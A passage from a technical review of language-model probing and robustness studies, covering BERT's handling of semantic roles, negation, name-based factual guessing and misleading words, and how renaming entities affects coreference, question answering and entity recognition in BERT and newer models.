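ROLE-88 is also small. BERT-base ranked the expected verb first in 13 sentences and BERT-large in 12. Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, calculated that its statistical power, the chance that it would reveal a real difference between the two best models, was only .26. They used GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI, to produce new sentences on the same pattern and discarded about two thirds of them by hand. The resulting set of 1,500 sentences, ROLE-1500, had a power of .72. BERT-base had the target verb in its top five for 20.3% of these sentences and BERT-large for 21.5%, so most of the larger model's top-five advantage disappeared.

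The larger set has a serious weakness of its own, though. When Shivagunde and colleagues gave 100 of the sentences to human annotators, the annotators' answers matched the target verb only 10% of the time and agreed with one another barely more than chance. If people can't guess the verb, a model's failure is weak evidence about how it handles roles. Shivagunde and colleagues also could not repeat the comparison between the two orders, because in some pairs the target verb was the same for both. The 75.0% and 86.4% results have therefore not been tested on the larger set.

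Lialin and colleagues reproduced those two figures and ran ROLE-88 on other models of the period. RoBERTa-large, which resembles BERT but was trained on about ten times as much text, had the expected verb in its top five for 55.7% of sentences, well ahead of BERT-large, but favoured the fitting completion in only 56.8%. Its results on the commonsense test are even stranger. The expected word was in its top five 82.4% of the time but ranked above the unsuitable alternatives only 29.4% of the time, although hardly any human had chosen those alternatives. There may be a scoring problem, and these numbers are not good evidence that BERT handles roles better than RoBERTa.

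These results cannot be assumed to hold for the text generators of 2025 and 2026. Denning and colleagues included three text generators in their 2025 study of reversed roles, but they measured internal vectors rather than predicted words, partly because a direct question about roles also tests whether the model understands the question. They also deliberately left out models with further training on human preferences, such as ChatGPT. The low scores in that study therefore don't show how often a current assistant would confuse who did what to whom in its answers.

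### Negation

Reversing the roles usually moved BERT's probabilities in the right direction, but in the simple part of NEG-136, Ettinger's negation test, adding "not" never changed which of two words BERT considered more probable. BERT had to complete sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", and Ettinger compared the probabilities of "bird" and "tree". Both versions of BERT gave the true word the higher probability in all of the affirmative sentences and none of the negative ones.

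BERT handled negation much better in more natural sentences. Given sentences like "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ___", BERT-base favoured the true word in 87.5% of the negative cases and BERT-large in all of them. On less natural sentences, about vitamins not being very good or bad, both again scored 0%. The comparison used only 16 base sentences, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Ettinger (2019), in the preprint *What BERT is not*, suspected that the natural statements were more common in the training text, and pointed out that "not" often does little to narrow down the next word. Many words, such as "tree" and "hammer", truthfully complete "A robin is not a ___", so learning what "not" implies there would do little to improve a model's word predictions.

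Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether pretraining could teach negation if the text contained enough of it. They trained a BERT from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. The language had 200 subjects and 20 adjectives in opposite pairs, so that anything good was also not bad. For 30% of the subjects, they withheld either the positive or the negative statements. The model correctly completed about 90% of the sentences it had seen, but only 20% of the withheld ones. After they fine-tuned it to label sentences true or false, it labeled all the withheld sentences correctly.

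Kassner and Schütze conclude that negation is hard to learn from word prediction but easy to learn from labels. Their results support the claim about labels well, at least for their artificial language. The claim about word prediction is less certain, because the model did just as badly on withheld positive sentences. Its difficulty may have been with generalising from a small artificial corpus rather than with negation.

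Shivagunde and colleagues reported that BERT was more sensitive to negation on their enlarged sets than on the original one, with BERT-large rising from 33.3% to between 40.3% and 53.5%. However, they counted a model as sensitive whenever its top prediction changed after "not" was added, even if the new word made the sentence false. In Ettinger's examples, BERT-large completed "A robin is a" with "bird" and "A robin is not a" with "robin", which would count as sensitivity even though the second sentence is false. The results on the larger sets therefore don't overturn the 0% result.

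Models from 2026 still have trouble with negated questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a negation, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 48.0% of cases, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. In the rest, they repeated the original answer, which was now wrong. When they changed it, over 95% of the new answers were of the right kind, such as another city. In the six open models for which Yoon and colleagues report the comparison, models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident of it. The researchers traced the repetition to a mechanism that suppresses the original answer, sometimes too weakly, whereas a person would use that answer to work out what to exclude.

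These percentages are not directly comparable with BERT's 0%, because the newer models had to produce an answer, while BERT only had to favour one of two words. The questions are also odd, since few people have reason to ask what is not the capital of Spain, and a reader might take the "not" for a mistake. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) summarises an audit by Elkins and Chun that used a more practical setting, questions about ethical decisions. Under simple negation, open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time.

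### Facts guessed from names

A relation probe classifies the link between two expressions in a sentence. Word prediction is better suited to testing whether BERT can supply a missing participant from what it learned in pretraining, given the other participant and the relation. LAMA, a test by Petroni and colleagues, turns stored facts into sentences with a blank for the missing participant. The fact that the actor Jean Marais was a native speaker of French becomes "The native language of Jean Marais is ___." On two of LAMA's collections of facts, BERT-base's first choice was right 29.2% of the time and BERT-large's 30.6%, averaged over the relations.

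Some of those answers can be guessed without knowing anything about the person. In *E-BERT*, Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) noticed that BERT-base gave French as the language of Jean Marais but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. It also gave Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and Albanian for Orane Demazis, who both spoke French. Since people with Italian-sounding names often speak Italian, guessing from the name scores fairly well.

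To estimate how much of BERT's score came from such guesses, Poerner and colleagues removed the questions whose answers could be guessed from a name. They first dropped every question whose answer was part of the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. For questions about people, they then asked BERT which language, city or country each part of the name was common in. If the correct answer was among BERT's top three predictions for either part, they dropped that question too. This second filter removed 58% of the native-language questions.

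| Questions | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| All | 29.2% | 30.6% |
| Without answers contained in the name | 22.3% | 24.6% |
| Also without revealing personal names | 20.2% | 23.0% |

A further experiment makes it unlikely that the remaining questions were simply harder. Poerner and colleagues replaced the word pieces of each name with a single vector for the person or thing, learned from Wikipedia's text and links and converted to a form that BERT could take as input. This version could not use the spelling of the name, and its score barely fell, from 29.1% on all the questions to 28.2% on the filtered ones.

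The filter may remove too many questions, because it drops any question where BERT associates the name with the right answer, even if BERT would have got the fact right without that help. So the 20.2% doesn't mean that BERT-base guessed all the rest, though a correct answer about Jean Marais is still poor evidence of a stored fact about him. *Static Embeddings as Efficient Knowledge Bases?* (2021) goes further and reports that BERT fills in such factual blanks no better than traditional context-free word vectors. It suggests that BERT may be picking, from words of the right type, the one most similar to the name.

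### Misleading context words

Kassner and Schütze found that adding a single word could make BERT-large get many questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. They called such a word a misprime, after the psychological technique of priming, in which one stimulus influences the response to the next. BERT-large completed "Birds can ___" with "fly", but completed "Talk? Birds can ___" with "talk". It ranked Moscow first and Kiev second as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, but with "Kiev?" in front of the sentence, it gave nearly all the probability to Kiev.

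The better the extra word suited the blank, the more questions BERT-large missed. The largest group of facts in the experiment had 7,034 questions, all of which BERT-large had answered correctly without the extra word. A random word in front made it miss 22.1% of them. A wrong answer of the right kind, such as the wrong country, made it miss 48.3%. Words that BERT had ranked highly for the blank, though clearly below the right answer, made it miss 59.9%. Even with twenty neutral sentences such as "Good to know" between the extra word and the question, BERT-large still missed 41.2%. On a smaller set of 386 birthplaces, BERT's own high-ranking wrong answers made it miss 99.5%.

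Kassner and Schütze take this as a sign that BERT matches patterns in the nearby text rather than recalling facts. The results with random words count against the strongest version of that view, since BERT kept most of its answers when the extra word was implausible. They also assume that people would ignore the misprimes, but they report no test on human readers. A word that has just appeared is quite likely to appear again, so someone reading "Kiev? Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of" might reasonably take the first word as a hint.

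BERT's error is harder to excuse in one of their examples, where the misleading word belongs to an ordinary sentence. Given "Tancred, regent of Antioch, played a role in the conquest of ___", BERT answered "Antioch" instead of the correct answer, "Jerusalem".

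## Replacing names: the experiment behind the 85% figure

Kassner and Schütze misled BERT by adding a name to the text. In *What's in a Name?*, Balasubramanian, Jain and colleagues (2020) replaced names already in the text and checked whether the answers changed. Rogers and colleagues take the 85% figure from the coreference result in that paper, and infer from it that BERT has no generic idea of a named entity. They describe the model in their survey as "out-of-the-box" BERT, but every BERT system in the experiment had been fine-tuned for a particular task.

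### Fifty names for every item

For each test item, a program finds a name, draws 50 replacements of the same type from a list, and makes 50 new versions of the text, changing every mention of the name. The system processes each version, and the program scores the output against the correct answer. The program then puts the lowest-scoring version into a "worst" test set and the highest-scoring version into a "best" test set. Stability is the share of items for which the system's prediction stays the same under all 50 names.

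Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced names in three tasks. For paraphrase detection, which means deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, they replaced company names in 218 pairs with others from the Fortune 500. For grammar correction, they used faulty sentences from English essays, 328 with a person's name and 82 with a country's. For coreference, they used 210 documents from OntoNotes, a standard collection. New personal names had the same gender as the old ones, and the replacement lists left out names from the training data.

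| | Paraphrase, companies | Grammar, people | Grammar, countries | Coreference, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 84.82 | 50.93 | 47.87 | 76.47 |
| Worst of 50 | 79.90 | 36.51 | 32.12 | 60.91 |
| Best of 50 | 90.03 | 58.32 | 51.47 | 87.85 |
| Random names, average | 85.53 | 49.96 | not published | 76.37 |
| Stability | 86.8% | 75% | 63.4% | 12.86% |

The scores are F1, except for grammar correction, which uses F0.5 to give precision more weight than recall. The coreference score covers only the group of expressions that refer to the renamed person. For the random-names row, Balasubramanian and colleagues made ten more test sets with randomly chosen names and averaged the results.

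Some of the changed answers are plainly wrong. When "Chris Hill our ambassador" became "Sam Rusnock our ambassador", the coreference system labeled the ambassador and "Speaker Gingrich" as the same man. When Oman and Venezuela replaced Greece and Bulgaria in a sentence about countries "in which the economy relies merely on tourism", the grammar system changed "relies" to "rely". Other changes did no harm. The grammar system added "and" before "living" in "I am 20 years old, living in Port-Said, Egypt", but not when China replaced Egypt, and both versions are acceptable English.

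The problem also occurred in a non-BERT grammar-correction system that generated the corrected sentence word by word. It scored 42.3 with the original personal names, 36.7 with the worst replacements and 45.24 with the best.

### What the 85% counts

A stability of 12.86% means that 27 of the 210 documents kept their predictions under all 50 names. The other 183, or 87%, did not, though the paper's text gives this share as 85%. The items were whole documents, which the text calls "test sentences". It describes their predictions as changing "with a single person name change", meaning that each version changed one person's name. The system still had 50 chances to change its output on every document.

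A document also contains many predictions, since a coreference system groups all the expressions in it. Balasubramanian and colleagues report that the output differed by two groups on average after a replacement, and by almost 17 in one document. So the survey's statement that replacing names "changes 85% of predictions" is wrong as worded. The experiment found that in about 85% of documents, at least one name out of 50 changed at least one prediction.

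The effect of a single replacement could be far smaller. Suppose each new name has the same chance p of changing something in a document, and the draws are independent. The document then survives all 50 with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this equal to the published stability gives

p = 1 − 0.1286^(1/50) ≈ 0.04

On these assumptions, a randomly chosen name would change the output for only 4% of documents. Real documents surely differ in sensitivity. Because the function (1 − p)⁵⁰ is convex, uneven sensitivity leaves more documents unchanged by all 50 names for a given average p, so 4% is the lowest average that fits the result. At the other extreme, if 183 documents changed with every name and 27 with none, the average would be 87%. Balasubramanian and colleagues did not publish the actual rate.

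Coreference F1 averaged 76.37 with random names and 76.47 with the original ones. This difference is much smaller than the standard deviation across the ten test sets, 1.04, so unfamiliar names did no measurable harm on average. But a new name can correct a mistake in one document and cause one in another, so the average could stay about the same even if predictions changed often.

Other experiments with one replacement per item provide a little more evidence. *Improving Generalization in Coreference Resolution via Adversarial Training* (Subramanian and Roth, 2019) tested a system built on ELMo rather than BERT. When people and places in OntoNotes were given names that did not occur in its training data, some as strange as "Vendemiaire Van Korewdit", F1 fell from 72.96 to 71.84. The average effect was again small, on a score that covers every group of mentions in the document.

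Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) give a closer estimate of the missing rate for BERT in *FLUKE*, a set of robustness tests that make one small change per item. They fine-tuned BERT to choose which of two people a pronoun refers to, then replaced names, places or everyday objects with ones from regions that are rare in training text. Of 100 answers, about 8% changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The items are much shorter than the OntoNotes documents, so the rate for those documents could easily be higher.

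People also change their answers sometimes. *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) tested people and pretrained models, including BERT-large, on sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", where readers can work out who "he" is only by using common sense. The sentences were changed in seven ways, one at a time, including by replacing the two candidates with new names or synonyms. Accuracy fell by similar amounts for people and models, but the models were much more likely to switch answers. The models were least stable when single words changed, as with new names, while people had more trouble with added clauses and the passive voice. BERT is therefore sensitive to names, and more so than human readers, though the 85% figure exaggerates this sensitivity.

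### Worst case and average case

Keeping the best and worst of 50 results produces a wide gap even if the names have no systematic effect. Suppose a system gives the right answer 96% of the time, and its errors fall at random across the versions of each item. The chance that it gets all 50 versions of an item right is 0.96⁵⁰, so its accuracy is 13% on the worst set and practically 100% on the best. With ten names per item, the worst-set accuracy would be 66%. The gap depends on how many names the experimenter tries, so comparing two systems on it makes sense only if both were tested with the same number of names.

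The 27-point coreference gap, from 60.91 to 87.85, partly results from this selection. The program also used the correct answers to choose the names, which nobody running a coreference system on new text could do. It would be a mistake to expect an accuracy of 87.85 from simply avoiding difficult names, or 60.91 on a newspaper full of unfamiliar people.

The worst case matters when someone can keep trying, such as a person who resubmits a message under different names until one gets it past a filter. The worst case also matters to a developer who wants to promise that a name will never affect the result. A worst-of-50 score can disprove that promise but can't confirm it, because a name outside the 50 might still change the result. The average under realistic names is more useful to a developer who wants to know how many errors to expect in tomorrow's news.

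Neither figure shows whether the same people always get the bad results. The worst set may contain a different name for every document, and each of those names may be harmless in other documents. For grammar correction, Balasubramanian and colleagues searched about 5,000 first names for ones that hurt performance in most sentences. The ten worst names lowered the score by only 1 to 1.5 points, and by 0.1 or 0.2 points on separate test sentences. At least in that system, the damage came from particular combinations of name and sentence.

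### Three explanations that failed

Balasubramanian and colleagues first suspected that the systems did worse on names that were rare in the fine-tuning data. In paraphrase detection, they found no strong link between a name's frequency and the systems' performance. The systems did better with Goldman, which appeared in four training pairs, than with Microsoft, which appeared in more than 30. They also did better with Facebook, which did not appear at all, than with either Microsoft or Google. The researchers suggest that BERT had picked up associations with these companies in pretraining.

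The number of word pieces in a name made little difference in grammar correction, where names with three or more pieces did about as well as names with one. But a few names were split in unlucky ways. BERT's vocabulary breaks "Injuin" into "In" and "juin", and the grammar system deleted the name from one sentence, perhaps because it treated the first piece as an unnecessary preposition.

The last suspected cause was BERT's training on masked words. Because the masks cover individual tokens, BERT can often guess a missing part of a name from the remaining parts. SpanBERT, a later variant, masks runs of neighbouring tokens and so has to predict more of a name from its context. It scored slightly higher overall, but its coreference stability was only 16.19% (34 documents, compared with 27 for BERT), and its worst and best scores were still 24 points apart.

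They didn't test some other possible causes. Coreference systems may have memorised links between names and titles, such as Obama and "President". *You are grounded!* (Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord, 2020) found that language models associate some first names with famous people, so that "Donald" suggests Trump even in sentences about somebody else, and that changing such names could alter the answers to questions about a text. This would fit the finding that no name is bad in every text, because an association with a president would matter only in some of them. It is a less obvious explanation for Sam Rusnock.

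### RESEMBLE: answering again with a familiar name

Balasubramanian and colleagues propose a repair, RESEMBLE, that does not change the system's weights. It runs the system once on the original text and again on a copy with a familiar name in place of the unfamiliar one, then combines the two sets of probabilities. It can also use several familiar names, which for coreference were the three most frequent personal names in the training data: George Bush, Bill Clinton and Ehud Barak.

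Let x be the original text, x₁ to x_M the copies with M familiar names, and y a possible answer. Let q be the probability that the program which finds names has marked this one correctly. The combined probability is

P_R(y) ∝ (1 − q) · P_T(y | x) + q · [P_T(y | x) · P(y | x₁) · … · P(y | x_M)]^(1/(M + 1))

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled so that they add up to one. The first term keeps the original answer in case the program marked something that isn't a name, since replacing it would then make nonsense of the text. The second is a geometric mean, which is high only if the original and the copies all make the answer fairly likely. P_T is the original probability after temperature scaling, a correction for overconfidence:

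P_T(y | x) = P(y | x)^(1/T) / Σ P(y′ | x)^(1/T)

The sum runs over all possible answers y′. Balasubramanian and colleagues set T to 2, which amounts to taking square roots and rescaling.

In an invented example, the system has to decide whether "he" is Sam Rusnock, the right answer, or Speaker Gingrich. It gives Rusnock a probability of 0.40 and Gingrich 0.60, so it gets the question wrong. When George Bush replaces Rusnock, it gives Bush 0.90 and Gingrich 0.10. Let q be 0.95.

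1. Temperature scaling turns 0.40 and 0.60 into 0.45 and 0.55.
2. The geometric means are √(0.45 × 0.90) = 0.64 for Rusnock and √(0.55 × 0.10) = 0.23 for Gingrich.
3. The weighted sums are 0.05 × 0.45 + 0.95 × 0.64 = 0.63 and 0.05 × 0.55 + 0.95 × 0.23 = 0.25.
4. After scaling, Rusnock has a probability of about 0.71, and the system gives the right answer.

The confident answer about Bush outweighed the less confident one about Rusnock. If the system had been confidently wrong about Bush, the same procedure could have turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

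| With one familiar name | Paraphrase | Grammar, people | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original names | 84.80 → 85.16 | 50.93 → 51.81 | 76.47 → 76.87 |
| Worst set | 79.90 → 82.71 | 36.51 → 47.09 | 60.91 → 68.31 |
| Best set | 90.03 → 86.91 | 58.32 → 55.38 | 87.85 → 82.6 |
| Random names | 85.53 → 85.48 | 49.96 → 51.47 | 76.37 → 76.78 |

Using three familiar names instead of one made little further difference. It raised the coreference score on the worst set to 69.43 and slightly lowered the grammar score.

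The gains on the worst sets are large, but they somewhat overstate how well the repair works. Balasubramanian and colleagues apparently reused the names that were worst for the original system and did not search for the names that were worst for the repaired one. Items chosen because one system fails on them will usually be easier for any system that makes different errors. For the same reason, the best sets should become harder, and they did. With random names, coreference improved by only 0.4 points, less than the standard deviation between the test sets. The repair makes the output depend less on the name, but it requires a second run and does not make the system much more accurate on average.

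In some of the documents it got wrong, the fine-tuned BERT could already work out whom "he" referred to if the person had a familiar name. RESEMBLE adds no training, so the extra 7.4 points on the worst set come from the same weights that produced the errors. The high score on the best set also suggests this, but the program picked those names using the correct answers, so some of the successes will be luck. The choice of George Bush, by contrast, depended only on how often the name occurs in the training data.

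This is evidence that the coreference system can often connect a person with later mentions, but does so less reliably for some names. The repair works by avoiding the unfamiliar name, so the result doesn't show that BERT has a general category of persons. It also doesn't show whether the problem starts in the vector for "Rusnock" or in how fine-tuning taught the system to use that vector.

### Why question answering looked robust

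Question answering was the exception in the experiment. Balasubramanian and colleagues took questions that mention a person from SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a span of a given passage. When they changed the name in both question and passage, F1 went from 82.0 to 81.9. They call the system "completely robust", but they tried only ten names per question instead of 50. They also don't specify whether 81.9 is the worst result or the average. If it is the average, coreference did just as well, since its average also fell by 0.1.

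The questions may have been easy to answer without the name. To find the year somebody was born, a system can look for a year near the word "born", whoever the person is. Yan, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming*, set a harder test by renaming the answer itself, so that the system had to pick out an unfamiliar person, organisation or place. They measured average performance across five renamed versions of each test set. The table shows the percentage of BERT-base's answers that were exactly right.

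| Collection | Original | Names of other answers | Names from databases | Random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 81.2 | 78.7 | 78.8 | 76.9 |
| Natural Questions | 64.4 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 |
| HotpotQA | 60.0 | 56.8 | 54.9 | 49.5 |
| SearchQA | 69.5 | 53.6 | 50.2 | 23.6 |
| TriviaQA | 73.4 | 59.0 | 50.4 | 25.4 |

On SQuAD, BERT was again fairly robust. Replacing only personal names lowered its score from 82.8 to 81.7, and replacing all three types of name with random letters lowered it by only about four points. On TriviaQA, substituting real names from databases lowered its score by 23 points. The model and the method were the same, so the difference must come from the datasets.

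Yan and colleagues think the difference between the datasets comes from how they were made. For SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, human workers marked the answer in the passage. SearchQA and TriviaQA pair a question with web text that contains the answer, but nobody checked that the text supports it. If a question asks for a British author and the passage mentions Jack Higgins without giving his nationality, the system can learn that Jack Higgins is a good answer to questions about authors, but it can't learn to find the evidence. The missing evidence also makes the test partly unfair, because a human reader might not be able to answer from the passage either once Jack Higgins has another name. In a small check on TriviaQA, about 13% of the replacements for people's names were also faulty.

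The table's columns help separate two reasons for the losses. Names from other answers in the test set are of a familiar kind, but any facts that BERT associates with the original person no longer apply. Substituting these names lowered the TriviaQA score by 14.4 points. Names from databases, which are mostly absent from the training answers, lowered it by another 8.6.

SpanBERT performed better than BERT with the unfamiliar names. It lost 5.2 points on TriviaQA between those two columns and scored 51.9 with random letters, twice BERT's score. This conflicts with the coreference result, where masking whole spans hardly improved stability. Yan and colleagues point out that SpanBERT's pretraining also includes predicting a span from the tokens at its edges, which is close to marking an answer. The benefit may be limited to such tasks.

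An average over many names can also hide poor performance on one group of names. BERT correctly answered 44.8% of the TriviaQA questions about people when the new names were Chinese, compared with 54.6% when they were from the United States. With SpanBERT, the gap was about four points. Among American first names, Yan and colleagues found no evidence that a name's popularity mattered.

They also found that new place names caused models more trouble than new people's names, and that large models were about as fragile as small ones. Siro and Ajayi (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, put African names into SQuAD and found instead that people's names caused the most trouble and that large models handled new names better than small ones. Which names are difficult evidently depends on the replacements and the dataset as well as the model.

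### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Newer models still change some answers when names change. In the pronoun test from Otmakhova and colleagues, changing names affected 8% of BERT's answers, 4% of Claude 3.5's, 6% of GPT-5's, and 10% of both GPT-4o's and DeepSeek R1's. With 100 items, differences this small could be due to chance, so the test shows no clear progress on names. GPT-5 did improve on BERT when the sentence was rewritten in the passive voice, which affected 9.5% of its answers and 35.8% of BERT's.

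Changing irrelevant words in a mathematics problem should not affect a model's answer, since the sum is the same whether Anna or Dongxin buys the apples. Regional names affected GPT-5 on only 1% of Otmakhova and colleagues' school problems, and GPT-4o on 5%. *Large Language Models Badly Generalize across Option Length, Problem Types* (2025) reports a larger effect from replacing irrelevant nouns in problems from the same collection: GPT-4o's score fell from 86.7% to 79.5%. The size of the drop depended on the new nouns. Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 83.5% to 82.0% when they were closely related to the old ones, and to 70.7% when they were not.

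Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, ran a more careful comparison. They took 100 Wikipedia introductions on famous topics, wrote twelve questions for each, and produced ten fictitious versions that changed every name, number and date but kept the logic. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest of the nine models, fell from 95.67% on the originals to 92.30% on the fictitious versions. Its error rate rose by more than three-quarters, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

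The models rarely gave the real-world answer from memory instead of reading the fictitious text. When they failed on reasoning questions about the fictitious versions, between 1.0% and 3.2% of their wrong answers matched the real-world ones. Familiar content made the reasoning more reliable in some other way, which Tighidet and colleagues do not explain. For the models they show in detail, accuracy was lower when about half of the details were replaced than when all of them were, probably because the text then contradicted facts about people and places that the model still recognised.

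The results for stories vary more. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) used a multiple-choice test on recognising insincere politeness. When the characters were renamed, a base model and three larger ones lost between 3.54 and 9.74 points, while a version trained for the task kept its accuracy. *STAGE* (2026) put pseudonyms into 151 screenplays and found only weak and uncertain effects for models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *CineSubBench* (2026) had five models write about films from their subtitles. All five scored lower with changed names, but the drop was statistically clear only for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

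The number of names in a text does not seem to account for such differences. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) compared two tests with long inputs and many names, and found a large drop in performance on one and almost none on the other. A drop also doesn't prove that a model had memorised the test. *ALIAS* (2026) renamed the parts of formal software specifications and found that a Qwen model's correctness fell by 4.9 points even on tasks it had never seen.

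None of these figures is comparable to the 12.86%. Otmakhova and colleagues changed each item once, and *MemoReason* and *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* averaged over several versions. If a current model changes its answer for 4% of names, and the changes are independent, a search over 50 names would find a change in 87% of items for that model too.

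## Adversarial tests of entity recognition and relation extraction

A coreference system can fail after a name change for many reasons unrelated to recognising a person. Entity recognition and relation extraction let us compare what BERT encodes with how it behaves more directly, because their labels are the properties that Tenney and colleagues' probes predict from BERT's vectors. If a system built on BERT stops recognising people when their names are unusual, it fails on the same property for which the probe scored 96.5.

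### From marked spans to running text

The comparison still isn't exact, because annotators had already marked the names for the entity probe. An entity recognition system receives plain text and tags each word as the first word of a place name, a later word of a place name, or outside any name, with similar tags for other types of name. *Breaking BERT* (Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij, 2021) illustrates a boundary error with "The Republic of China bought flowers". When "purchased" replaces "bought", the system tags only "China" as a place instead of the full name.

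Researchers usually test relation extraction in a way that is closer to probing. They mark both mentions in the sentence, and the system only has to name the relation between them or decide that there is none. In "Obama was born in Honolulu", the relation is "place of birth". But this system has also been fine-tuned, so its failures may come from what it learned from the labelled examples.

### When a new name leaves the label unchanged

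An attack that replaces names assumes that the correct label stays the same. Dirkson and colleagues discuss replacing "Japan" with "China" in "Tokyo is the capital of Japan". The sentence becomes false, but its last word is still a country, so an entity recognition system should give it the same label. A relation extraction system should also give the same answer, since the sentence still presents one place as the capital of another. The correct answer for a fact-checking system, however, would change from true to false.

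Whether a replacement changes the correct label also depends on the set of labels. OntoNotes has one label for countries, cities and states, and another for places such as mountain ranges. Replacing "Japan" with "the Alps" would therefore change the correct label in OntoNotes, but not in CoNLL-2003, which has a single label for places. *Pointing out the Shortcomings of Relation Extraction Models with Semantically Motivated Adversarials* (Nolano, Blum and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar problem with "He lives in Italy", where replacing "Italy" with a city may change the correct relation from country of residence to city of residence.

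Replacing an entity with another of the same type can keep the label correct but leave the sentence making no sense. Agarwal, Wallace and colleagues (2020), in *Entity-Switched Datasets*, point out that "Mayo Clinic" can't reasonably replace "Bank of America" in a sentence about withdrawing money. Both are organisations, but a system that used the context properly might do worse on the new sentence. Agarwal and colleagues therefore sorted organisations into groups such as banks, newspapers and sports teams, and made replacements only within a group.

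A replacement can also remove the only evidence for the label. *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition* (Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "James won the league". A person or a team can win a league, so readers recognise James as a person only because they know the name. If an unfamiliar personal name replaces "James", the correct label is still "person", but a reader may be unable to tell.

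### Attacks on entity recognition

Dirkson and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of BERT-base on each of four collections, two general and two medical. They took about 500 test sentences from each collection and attacked only the entities the model had labelled correctly.

To attack a name, they drew 50 others of the same type from the collection and discarded any that changed the sentence's meaning too much, according to an automatic similarity measure. The attack succeeded if any remaining name received a wrong label. To attack the context, they left all the names alone and ranked the other words by importance:

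I(w) = F(X) − F(X without w)

Here F is the score that the system gives the correct label in sentence X. If deleting w also changed the predicted label, they added the rise in the wrong label's score to w's importance. They then replaced the words one by one, most important first, with synonyms of the same part of speech, until the whole entity had a wrong label or no words were left to replace.

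| | News (CoNLL-2003) | Online posts (W-NUT 2017) | Diseases (NCBI) | Diseases and chemicals (BC5CDR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New context: entity wholly wrong | 36.3% | 42.2% | 20.2% | 38.8% |
| New context: entity partly wrong | 51.0% | 51.6% | 29.3% | 45.9% |
| New name: entity wrong | 97.5% | 89.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Share of new-name errors that were misses | 21.3% | 71.4% | 100% | 86.1% |

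In news text, the system usually detected the new name but gave it the wrong type. In the other collections, it mostly missed the name. The figure for diseases is 100% because that collection has only one entity type, so the system can't assign the wrong one.

The figures for new names are worst cases, like the 85% for coreference. By the same calculation, an average error rate of only 4% to 10% per name would be enough to produce them, though the true average could again be much higher, especially as the similarity filter may have left fewer than 50 names. Dirkson and colleagues conclude that BERT cannot predict entities correctly from context alone, but their result doesn't show this, because the system may have correctly labelled most of the names they tried.

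The replacements that worked were usually rarer in the training data than the originals, so *Knowledge discovery from patient forums* (Dirkson, 2022) describes the attack as replacing entities with rarer ones. In news text, however, the frequencies did not differ significantly, and the system could fail just because "NEW YORK" replaced "New York".

The context attacks also depended on a search that ranked words by importance. Without the ranking, the success rate fell from 37.3% to 9.5% in a comparison on news text. Most of the effective changes were within two words of the name, often to a verb, and a single change was enough in more than three-quarters of cases on the two general collections. Some synonyms were odd, such as "salubrious" for "healthy". Human judges rated sentences with changed context as less grammatical, but found no significant loss when only the name had changed.

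Pretraining on scientific text did not help. BioBERT, which was pretrained on biomedical text in addition to BERT's original text, was about as vulnerable as BERT to context changes. SciBERT, which has its own scientific vocabulary, was more vulnerable and got 26.4% of diseases and 45.0% of diseases and chemicals wholly wrong. Replacing names caused errors in both models on over 99% of entities.

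### Difficult names and ordinary names

In *RockNER*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2021) replaced each name in OntoNotes once and measured F1. They looked up each original name in Wikidata, a public database, and chose another entity of the same narrow class, so the Italian city of Bari might replace Beijing. For people's names, they instead combined first, middle and last names at random. They also made a version with new context words predicted by BERT.

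Their BERT system's F1 was 90.6 on the original text, 59.2 with new names, 85.8 with new context words, and 54.6 with both. They infer that such systems memorise names and make little use of context. But according to a footnote, they kept only the Wikidata names that the tested systems mislabelled when the name stood alone as a sentence. They chose the new context words by testing how replacements affected an older, weaker system that did not use BERT. Only the names were chosen to be difficult for BERT, so the gap between 59.2 and 85.8 exaggerates how much more names matter than context.

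Agarwal and colleagues used common names instead. They took 20 typical names from each of several populous countries, replaced every person's name in the CoNLL-2003 test set with a single name, repeated this for each name, and averaged the results. The table shows some of BERT-large's word-level scores.

| Names of people | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3 | 98.1 | 98.2 |
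| United States, common | 98.4 | 99.7 | 99.1 |
| India | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.6 |
| Nigeria | 98.2 | 90.2 | 93.8 |
| United States, difficult | 98.1 | 88.5 | 92.3 |
| Indonesia | 97.8 | 85.8 | 92.0 |
| Vietnam | 98.0 | 84.2 | 89.8 |

Even the Vietnamese names lowered F1 by only 8.4 points. Common American names raised F1, because the original news text contains people from many countries. The difficult American names included Native American and African American names, and names that are also places or ordinary words, such as Madison and Brown. When Agarwal and colleagues also replaced places and organisations, F1 for all entities fell from 94.4 to 91.5 with Indian names and to 88.2 with Vietnamese names.

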